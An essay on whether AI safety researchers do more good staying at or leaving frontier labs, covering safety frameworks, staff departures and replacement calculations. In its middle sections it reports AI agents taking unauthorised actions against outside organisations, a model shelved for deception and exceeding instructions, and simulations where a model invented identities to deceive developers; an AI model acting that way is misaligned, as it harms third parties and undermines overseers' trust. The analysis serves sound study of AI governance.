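Safety staff have no veto at any point. The company's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and its chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The framework states that the group can't "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, although OpenAI (2025) had said the committee itself had the authority to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

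An adviser can still have a lot of influence. In April 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that Sandhini Agarwal had been chairing the advisory group for two months. An OpenAI spokesperson said Agarwal was making all the judgments about which safeguards were necessary. The framework doesn't name the group's members.

The rules also let OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A safety researcher who asks for a delay could therefore face a version of the race argument that the company's own rules allow.

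At Google DeepMind the advice also goes to executives, but testing is less closely tied to each launch. The company sets its warning levels some way below the point of real danger, and Shah thinks it can then rely on a test from a month earlier or on the previous model's results, because abilities grow fairly smoothly. He argues that compulsory testing just before a launch encourages staff to design tests that run quickly. However, DeepMind does test for harmful tendencies, such as inciting violence, before every launch, and Shah said sufficiently bad results stop the launch.

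Anthropic gave one safety role a formal share in launch decisions. Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision, and had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. But the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, so the policy did not give ordinary safety researchers a vote.

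Some staff have their largest effect earlier, by helping to write the rules. Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's frontier safety work led to its Frontier Safety Framework, and that a fairly small group of teams advises the company on policy and planning. A well-drafted threshold can keep affecting decisions after its author has left, until someone changes it.

### GPT-4o and the time to test

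OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Jan Leike left. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety team's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI was then working under a beta version of its framework, which had already set up the Safety Advisory Group to advise the leadership and the board. The testers could report their findings but could not change the launch date on their own authority. They finished the tests, and the company launched on schedule.

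The hurried testing of GPT-4o suggests that its testers had limited influence over the launch, because they apparently couldn't get more time, which is the most basic thing a tester needs. The rush doesn't prove that the model was dangerous.

The complaint resurfaced in April 2025, when, according to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson said the company's practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions weren't "very fair". Shah, who works at a different company, described similar pressure there. Safety staff can push back and ask for more time, but only up to a point.

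The team's leadership was changing too. Aleksander Mądry headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran these tests, until the company moved him to other research in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the post by April 2025. Another former employee said that while working at OpenAI they could never tell what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise, or who was responsible. If that was a common experience, many staff would have struggled to tell whether their efforts to make the company safer were working.

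### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was full of commitments. Shah recalled in December 2025 that later versions had weakened much of this language. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee trying to steal a model. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, mostly dropped the word "commitment", according to a note Wiblin added to Shah's interview. It also dropped the company's promise to stop training more capable models if it could not have the necessary safeguards ready.

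Many safety researchers distrust fixed rules, so the softening of Anthropic's rules was not necessarily a defeat for its safety staff. Shah thinks the strong wording was a mistake and that softening it probably made Anthropic better at safety. As an example, he says that two or three years earlier, many people in the field wanted to add more alignment research to models' training text so that the models could help with that research. The prevailing opinion is now close to the opposite, partly because a model might learn to imitate the malicious AIs it reads about and partly because it could learn how to get around the safeguards. A company that had committed to the earlier plan would now be obliged to do something harmful.

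Shah also thinks such promises don't work. He says a company that wants to escape a commitment in a blog post will manage it, and he believes Anthropic's revisions show this. Shah, who works at Google, says he trusts its statements more because it is so wary of promising anything.

Wiblin replied that commitments can also help rival companies coordinate, and that they give outsiders something specific to demand, since "We will do the right thing" is very hard to campaign on. Commitments matter to employees as well. A researcher who joined Anthropic partly because the company had promised to stop in certain circumstances lost that reason in February 2026.

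If written rules are weak, influence depends on having knowledgeable and well-motivated people close to the decision. Shah doesn't think those people have to be employees, so this isn't necessarily an argument for staying. He thinks outside auditors with good access would also work, and would be free of some of the biases that affect company staff. If he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be something like AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that compares the companies' safety practices in detail.

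### The training pauses of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI took unauthorised actions against outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. At about the same time, OpenAI was testing Astra, a new model with unusually strong cyber abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

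OpenAI then slowed down, in what Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for better evidence of alignment. Many other jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure computing environments, and safety and alignment work would move first.

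These decisions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

OpenAI also gave some of its staff a stronger power to stop work. When the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default in most of the procedures described so far, which let work continue unless somebody proves there is a problem. But safety staff share the power with researchers who may want the run to continue, and it applies only to work inside the company, not to the decision to launch.

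It is difficult to say how much credit safety staff deserve for all this. OpenAI named no employees in its announcement and didn't describe who proposed or opposed the pause. The framework already required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out suitable safeguards, so at least part of the slowdown followed from a rule written more than a year earlier. The people who wrote that rule and those who tested Astra against it probably made a difference, but the incidents would also have put any management under pressure.

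Two other details are less flattering. OpenAI admitted that before the incidents its monitoring had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. Nanda had said that a safety team has in some sense failed if the company has to scramble for a fix after something goes wrong, because the team's job is to have the fix ready. By that demanding standard, OpenAI's safety staff had built part of what the company needed, but the company had not applied it widely enough. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

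OpenAI was also late in updating its safety framework. In 2025 it had expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September the company released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The safety work seems to have changed the conditions of the launch and some of its timing, but it did not delay the release for long.

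Cotra noted that Anthropic also delayed training. Because two rivals did so, it is less likely that one persuasive person caused either delay. The incidents are the more obvious common cause, though safety staff may still have decided how the companies used the time.

### OpenAI scraps Astra 6.1

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

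OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 the day before its annual event for developers, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company dropped the model because it had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision.

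This is better evidence of influence than the summer's pauses. A named safety leader presented test results that her company's leaders could have ignored, and they canceled a planned product. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive or someone the chief executive had chosen. Jain's public explanation doesn't make clear whether the safety team had to argue for the cancellation or whether everyone agreed once they saw the scores. If everyone agreed, the test still mattered, but a competent successor could perhaps have run it.

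OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. He gives less weight to the suspicion that OpenAI scrapped the model as a publicity stunt, because many people who work on AI clearly believe the dangers are real.

The case fits something Shah had said the previous December. He thinks a company can usually predict a new model's abilities from the last one, but that the model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot between versions because small differences in post-training can have large effects. A safety margin based on the previous model doesn't protect against such changes, so someone has to test the new model before release.

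The cancellation stopped one release, but OpenAI said it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

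Jackson mainly objects that OpenAI shouldn't be making this decision at all. A company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI may not. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. An employee can generally influence only their own employer, whereas a regulator could hold every company to the same standard. For a researcher with the skills to help set up such a system, this is a reason to leave.

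Regulation has already begun to affect these decisions in a smaller way. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. As more safety steps become legal requirements, staff will find it harder to claim credit for those steps, though they may be in a better position to insist on them.

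### Influence that outsiders can't see

Most successful advice probably never becomes public. A manager who takes a researcher's advice in a meeting has no reason to announce it, and a company that postpones a launch before setting a public date has nothing to explain. A researcher who publicly claimed credit would also damage the trust that Nanda thinks makes an adviser effective. So it would be unfair to conclude from a thin public record that safety staff achieve little.

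Failed attempts to influence a launch also stay hidden, because employees who lose the argument usually can't discuss it publicly. Outsiders tend to hear about it only if someone leaks the story or resigns. Companies, however, choose which of their cautious decisions to publicise.

Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of a safety team's influence. Suppose a team recommends ten delays in a year. Managers quietly accept six and reject four, and someone leaks one of the rejections. The public sees a team that failed the only time it tried. At another company, managers privately reject nine delays and announce the one they accept. That team appears to have a perfect record, although the first team secured six times as many delays.

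Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold details of a dangerous ability, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often executives rejected safety advice. Under its framework, OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations on a model, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Without revealing anything about how to build a weapon, the company could publish yearly counts of the launches the group reviewed, the times it asked for changes and the times leadership went ahead without them.

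In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include discussions with employees, so the assessors could also ask safety staff which recommendations the leadership had turned down in the past year and compare the answers with the advisory group's records.

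## Being replaced by someone less careful

Saachi Jain had been running safety systems at OpenAI for less than three months when the company cancelled Astra 6.1. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 after two years in the post. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company named Jain interim head while it looked for a permanent one.

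Anyone considering resigning from a frontier lab has to guess what their successor would do. Many who argue for staying expect that the company would hire someone who cares less about catastrophe, and that this would make it more dangerous than if the first person had stayed.

A selection effect gives a reason to expect a less careful successor. If the best candidate for a job refuses because the work might contribute to a disaster, the company makes an offer to its next choice. Whoever finally accepts either had no such worries or took the job despite them. The same thing happens when a worried employee resigns and the company advertises the post again.

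The effect may be weaker than it looks for safety jobs. People apply to an alignment team largely because they are already worried, so the next candidate has probably read the same papers and has similar fears. The gap between candidates should be wider for a management job that also attracts people from the product side. The effect also depends on how much the job leaves to judgment. Views about extinction won't change the score a model gets on a fixed test of biological knowledge, but they may influence where someone sets the passing score.

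Named employees seldom make this argument in full, perhaps because it means publicly predicting that their employer will make poor hires. It appears more often in forum debates about whether people worried about AI risk should work at OpenAI.

### How much worse the successor has to be

The comparison J − (R + A) sets the good a person does in the lab job against a successor's good plus what the person could add elsewhere. But nobody who is about to resign knows whether the company will fill the post. So R has two parts: r, the chance that the company fills it, and B, the good that a successor would do. Staying wins if

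J − rB − A

is above zero. The numbers below are invented, but they show how easily the answer changes.

| Situation | J | r | B | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successor is nearly as good | 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 5 | −1.3 |
| The successor is much worse | 10 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| The company will probably close the post | 10 | 0.2 | 7 | 5 | 3.6 |
| The successor does harm | 10 | 0.9 | −3 | 5 | 7.7 |
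| The job does harm, and the successor would do more | −2 | 0.9 | −6 | 5 | −1.6 |
| The same harmful job, with little to do elsewhere | −2 | 0.9 | −6 | 1 | 2.4 |

The top two rows differ only in the successor. With these figures, the break-even value of B is about 5.6, so expecting a somewhat less careful successor isn't enough to justify staying. The researcher has to expect one who would do at most slightly more than half as much good. Few people could estimate a stranger's work that precisely, and most have a motive to guess low, because doing so is flattering and lets them keep the job.

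J can be negative, because a researcher might add more danger by making a company's models more useful and speeding up its work than they remove. By this sum, the researcher in the last row should still stay, because a replacement would do worse and the researcher has little to offer elsewhere. Many people find that conclusion repugnant, and anyone doing harmful work could use the same reasoning. The sum can't settle whether to stay, because it leaves out whether taking part is wrong in itself.

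Replacement also happens outside the labs. If an independent group can fund only one more researcher, a person who leaves a lab to take the job displaces another applicant, so the move adds only the difference between what the two would contribute. Defenders of staying emphasized this when funding for safety research was scarce. It applies less to a well-funded group such as METR, which probably has more trouble finding people than money.

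### What Boaz Barak says about staying at OpenAI

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, works on OpenAI's alignment team. In forum comments in 2026, he wrote that safety and alignment staff there don't feel "disempowered" and that people across the company had heard the year's warning shots "loud and clear". He acknowledged his bias and declined to argue the point, saying he hoped the company would show improvement "with deeds rather than words".

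He advises choosing a job where one can measure the good one does within roughly a year, since anything beyond that is extremely uncertain. Someone who followed this advice would give little weight to guesses about a successor and a lot to J, the part they can observe. He doesn't claim that a worse person would take his place, or that frontier labs are the best place for a safety researcher.

Barak was answering critics of the replacement argument who say that if the company gets worse when careful people leave, its failures will become visible sooner and governments will act sooner. He says he has long distrusted any plan to make things worse now so that they can be better later, because people who try it usually only make things worse. He adds that nobody can control how much damage the next warning shot will do.

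That seems right as a reply to anyone who wants safeguards to fail. It doesn't apply to a colleague who wants to leave because another job is better, and Barak doesn't claim it does.

### Ten people at a careless company

The most detailed account of what a few worried employees could do comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the nonprofit whose work on AI control Rohin Shah praised. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that is in a great hurry and bad at safety. It talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models might work against it, though ten of its employees do.

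Those ten could do the same sorts of things as the staff of a responsible company. They could gather evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, put safeguards in place, or research how to make a model trustworthy enough to take over some of the work. But they could ask for much less. Shlegeris assumes they have perhaps 3 percent of the company's computing power and almost no political capital, so the company has to find it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

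Their measures therefore have to use few resources and not interfere with anyone's work, because managers will undo a safeguard that slows down another team. Shlegeris prefers techniques that keep the complicated parts within the ten people's own team. He also assumes that people at the company who volunteer for a task mostly get to decide how to do it, as is common in start-ups.

They would also need help from outside the company, where Shlegeris expects far more worried people than inside it. He wants these outsiders to prepare research that is ready for the ten to adopt. If one careless company is well ahead of the rest, he thinks more careful rivals should perhaps prioritize research that company could use over reducing the risks from their own models. If several careless companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave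 general research to others.

He concludes that under these conditions "Ten is much better than zero", and that the group could substantially reduce the risk if its members were really thoughtful.

Shah objected in a comment on *Ten people on the inside* that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, because a large company's software is complicated and any change to it has to satisfy many people. He allowed one partial exception for monitoring the company's internal use of its models after the fact, ideally combined with analysis the company wants anyway. He also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve much. Shlegeris's side conceded that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill.

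The two sides also disagreed about computing power. Ten people out of a thousand researchers would get 1 percent if it were divided by headcount, but Shah estimated they would get about 0.3 percent because the company would value their work less than other people's. He thought they could still do useful work with that amount. Another commenter pointed out that 3 percent of a company's computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, let alone what the team received.

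Another comment describes ways the plan could fail no matter how capable the ten people are. The company might stop teams from sharing information with each other. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment are troublesome and stop hiring them. Or, once AI can do most of the research, a small trusted group might run the important project without telling anyone else. The last scenario looks less far-fetched than it did in January 2025, now that AI writes most of the code at the leading labs.

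I take the disagreement to be mostly about how much ten people could do, since neither side thinks they could do nothing.

 

Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because so many others would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. In the sum, B is close to J there. The replacement argument is therefore weakest where many staff are worried about safety and strongest where very few are, though those few may have no influence.

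The number of safety staff varies enormously between companies. In March, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. OpenAI had around 200 of them and Elon Musk's xAI had two or three, so a third or fourth person at xAI would be a better example of Shlegeris's case than anyone at OpenAI.

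### When the most worried people leave first

A resignation can also change the people who remain. Forum writers call this evaporative cooling, because a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape.

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 10, 15 percent and so on up to 50, for an average of 27.5 percent. If the three most worried resign, the average among the other seven is 20 percent, though none of them has changed their mind. A colleague at 35 percent, who used to be fairly typical, is now the most worried of those who remain and may be the next to resign.

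Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, similarly told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that majority opinion and staff incentives determine which views count as reasonable at a company. He wasn't surprised that AI companies conclude that humanity is better off if they win.

When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024, his exit prompted his close colleague Rosie Campbell to resign too, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

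If this happens often, part of the good a person does by staying is keeping some colleagues there, and J is larger than their own work suggests. But a worried researcher who spends years among less worried colleagues will probably come to think more like them, which shrinks the difference between that researcher and a successor. A resignation can also alarm those who stay and make them more careful.

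Staff can become quieter without anyone resigning. After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, they wrote in a letter that the company's statements about the firing had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and denied that the researchers' safety concerns were the reason. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but either way, colleagues who saw them may well have become more careful about what they say.

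### Who took over at OpenAI

OpenAI has lost more prominent safety staff than the other two companies, so it offers the best test of what happens next.

When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024, John Schulman, another co-founder, seemed likely to take over the Superalignment work, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024). By August Schulman had left too. Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Goldman that by his estimate about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not give its own count.

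Some of the research continued. Kokotajlo himself said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

OpenAI next dissolved Brundage's AGI Readiness team, when he left the company. His *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* credits the teams he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Fortune reported that part of the AGI Readiness team's work went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage didn't specify where the other staff were going.

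Joshua Achiam stayed longer. He led the Mission Alignment team until February 2026, when OpenAI disbanded it and made him chief futurist. He resigned that July, days before news of Heidecke's departure broke, as Gizmodo noted.

The August 2026 dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about what "disbanded" means. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's subjects, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team but said that the research leaders for these subjects all reported to Jain. Such an arrangement can put the people who assess a danger next to the engineers who can fix it, but it can also leave nobody whose main job is to assess all the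 dangers together.

None of the known successors looks indifferent to safety. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, and Jain had led safety teams there before she replaced him. In February 2026, the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. Paul Christiano is as worried as almost anyone in the field, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that he had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company.

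Jain's case comes closest to a direct test. About eleven weeks after Heidecke's departure became public, she explained why the company was dropping a flagship model that had failed its alignment tests. Nobody knows whether he would have handled it better, but a fear that the next head of safety would approve everything would have been mistaken, at least on that occasion. And because OpenAI promoted her from within, somebody then had to do her old job, so the person who actually filled the gap Heidecke left may be a newcomer several levels down whom the public has never heard of.

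OpenAI's record therefore better supports a different fear, that the company will close the post. For the leaders of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, r turned out to be low, and the third row of the table shows that a low r favours staying even when a good successor is available. That row also assumes that the job is still worth 10, but a company willing to dissolve a team when its leader leaves may not have given that leader many resources. If the team can't get the chips it needs, the job might be worth 4, and with the other numbers unchanged the result is then −2.4.

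### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

It is hard to say whether OpenAI has more safety staff than it did before the exodus. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, described the company's safety groups in court during Musk's case against it, and a news update, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), gave the total in its headline. That looks like a large recovery from Kokotajlo's figure of 16.

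The two figures cover different people. Kolter's groups include people who build guardrails for current products, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations, while Kokotajlo counted only people working on the long-term dangers of AGI. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the two disbanded teams' research, but he did not say how much. A researcher can learn very little from either number about whether their kind of work would continue if they left.

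The leadership kept changing as well. The head of Preparedness left that post in 2025, as his predecessor had in 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), OpenAI had by mid-August 2026 lost Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams there. Even if every successor is careful, each has to learn the job and win managers' trust. B should include this downside of leaving.

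### Did the departures cause the decline?

The order of events at OpenAI is weak evidence that the company became less careful because careful people left. OpenAI's leaders had been refusing the Superalignment team's requests for computing power before Leike resigned, and the board members most focused on AGI safety lost their seats in November 2023. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the board crisis "sort of sealed the deal", so for him, at least, the decline came first and caused the departure.

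The closing of safety teams and the departure of safety staff may share a cause. Sam Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats that remark as the most telling explanation so far for the departures. Such an attitude in a chief executive, or commercial pressure, could lead to both whether or not any particular person stayed.

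The departures of 2026 were also part of a wider turnover. In the same few weeks, OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer as it prepared to go public. Axios attributed the changes mainly to strategy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* points out that people leave companies for many reasons, and that it would be unfair to assume without evidence that those who left shared a disagreement about safety.

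Anthropic kept far more of its worried staff than OpenAI did, yet it narrowed its security standard in 2025 and in 2026 dropped its promise to stop training. So a company's commitments can weaken without mass departures. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a model after most of its best-known safety researchers had left. These are only two companies, and the incidents at OpenAI would have alarmed almost anyone, but these cases give little support to the idea that a lab's caution depends on whether particular people stay.

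None of this shows that the departures were harmless. OpenAI might have monitored its training runs more widely before the summer of 2026 if Leike's team had stayed intact for those two years and a dozen more experienced people had been asking for it, but nobody can test this.

### Safety staff as reassurance

Critics of staying have a more damaging reply than "you are replaceable". They say that a small safety team helps a careless company recruit idealistic engineers and gives executives something to mention when a regulator or journalist asks whether the company takes the danger seriously. This is called safetywashing. On this view, Shlegeris's ten people might do more good by leaving, because the company would then look as careless as it is.

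The Superalignment team is the critics' best example. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Whatever OpenAI intended, the public heard about that promise ten months before it learned that the team was short of computing power.

This objection matters mainly when the researcher's presence reassures people more than a successor's would. In the second row of the table, staying wins by 3.2. If the reassurance does 4 points of harm and a successor would provide just as much of it, J falls to 6 and B to −2. Staying still wins by 2.8, because the company gets its reassurance whoever holds the post. But a famous researcher reassures people more than an unknown one. If the successor's presence would do only 1 point of harm, B falls only to 1 and the margin shrinks to 0.1.

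Safetywashing is therefore a serious objection for the few people whose names a company can use, but a weak one for a junior engineer who builds monitors. The objection is stronger if a researcher keeps quiet about the danger in order to stay, because the company can then use their name without being embarrassed by their opinions.

Defenders of staying also doubt that a mass resignation would end the reassurance a safety department provides. Much of ordinary model training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or stop flattering its users, can pass for alignment research, and few politicians could tell the difference. The company could therefore keep a safety department in which almost nobody worries about catastrophe. That is a fair point about what the company could claim, but hundreds of researchers resigning and saying why would be hard to explain away.

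Researchers can judge this for their own team by comparing what their employer says publicly about the team with the staff, chips and access it gets. Members of the Superalignment team had the figures to do so within months.

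## The claim that a careful company should be at the front

Researchers who stay because they fear a careless successor can still think badly of the company, but those who stay because of the race argument need a higher opinion of it. That argument, which depends on four premises, defends the employer, and defends the employee only for helping it succeed.

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whichever company stops.
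2. This company is more careful than its rivals.
3. A place at the front lets the company lower the total danger, including the danger from other companies' models.
4. The danger it removes is greater than the danger it adds by speeding up the field.

People often use the argument to show that a careful company should exist and then conclude that it should lead. A small calculation shows why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Suppose the company's example cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction c, and the speed it adds raises the chance by a fraction s. The company then multiplies the chance by (1 − c)(1 + s), and does good only if this is below 1. With invented figures, a company in second place might have c = 0.15 and s = 0.10, which gives 0.935, a 6.5% reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. In first place it might have more influence but also push everyone to move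 faster, with c = 0.20 and s = 0.25, which gives exactly 1, so the company would leave the chance unchanged.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others upward more strongly, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still pull others upward, only less powerfully. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its choices, though he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

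### Karnofsky's three routes

Holden Karnofsky gave one of the fullest defences of the strategy in a July 2025 conversation with Wiblin. He had joined Anthropic that year and is married to its president and co-founder, and he told listeners he was not neutral. The marriage was also part of his reason for taking the job, because he thought a nonprofit's great advantage is its independence and nobody would have considered him independent wherever he worked. He did not think everyone who cares about AI safety should follow him.

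Karnofsky argues that a competitive frontier company can reduce risk in ways that others can't, or can't nearly as well, and he describes three of them.

A careful company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Karnofsky compared this with farm animal welfare campaigns that Open Philanthropy funded while he worked there. Activists asked grocers and fast food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed because the pledge was cheap and the protests were embarrassing, and by his rough estimate they kept about half of the pledges, maybe more. But somebody first had to work out what a cage-free standard was. He wants AI companies to do the equivalent work, and he accepts that it will improve the situation without making it good.

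Responsibility can also help a company recruit. If talented people prefer a careful employer, rivals that want to hire them have to become more careful too, and may come up with measures of their own. Amodei says he uses this deliberately. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

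The remaining route Karnofsky describes is to inform the world. A company with powerful, popular models can see how the models behave and how people use them, and it can publish what it finds even if no rival changes anything.

None of this obviously requires a company to be in first place. A company with the second-best model still has plenty of users to study, and candidates will mention a good employer's practices whether or not it tops the benchmarks. Karnofsky claimed that the company must be a credible competitor. He had once doubted that any company could do this while keeping safety as its top priority. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, but warned that "this may not last".

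### Tigers and prisoners

Many critics see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, two players would both do better if both held back, but each gains by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so both do. On this view, a company that races is part of the problem, even if it sincerely regrets the race.

Karnofsky agrees that if AI were like littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone stopped, a decent person should stop. But he thinks AI is different because too many of the people building it don't want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the danger or because they consider the gamble a good one. He compared the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where someone who tries to kill the tigers has not "defected" against them.

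The disagreement is about whether rivals would rather everyone slowed down or everyone raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would rather everyone slowed down, so both could gain from a deal. Karnofsky thinks important rivals would rather everyone raced. He expects that if Anthropic withdrew, they would celebrate, and investment and talent would flow to them. He also imagined everyone as worried as he is staying away from AI companies. Progress would slow a little, which he would like, but he thinks the result would be worse overall because only unworried people would be left at the companies.

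Some philosophers say a person should choose as though choosing for everyone who reasons similarly. Karnofsky replied that his rivals don't reason like him, so his decision to hold back would have little or no connection with what they decide. Carlsmith makes the same point in a footnote about companies that intend to go ahead regardless.

This picture of the industry was plausible in July 2025 but looked less certain fourteen months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits with government support, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who agreed in reply that there was a need to "pace the frontier" and said his company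 had been discussing it for weeks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably.

If Altman meant what he said, Anthropic's closest rival would rather slow down together than race, and the two companies are in a prisoner's dilemma after all. By Karnofsky's own ethics, Anthropic should then be working hard for a deal. But Altman gave up nothing by agreeing, and his agreement doesn't bind Meta or any Chinese developer, so Karnofsky could fairly say that Anthropic still has rivals who would race whatever it did.

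### Whether the company does good, and whether one person does

When Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that Anthropic might play an important role in that outcome. He saw no adequate plan for building superintelligence there or anywhere else. In his view, medical and economic benefits couldn't justify the risk, and the only viable justification was that someone else might build it anyway.

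He nevertheless judged that Anthropic's expected benefits to the world outweighed its expected harms. The benefits he counted included frontier-model research that others could use, public demonstrations of alarming behaviour, and support for regulation. The harms were the company's contributions to racing and to risky development. He said he felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the current one.

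Carlsmith saw the weakness of that thought experiment, which is that without Anthropic its staff would be somewhere else, and some of them might be doing more good there. He was also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when doing so would be very expensive. He was less sure than he would have liked that Anthropic did more good than harm.

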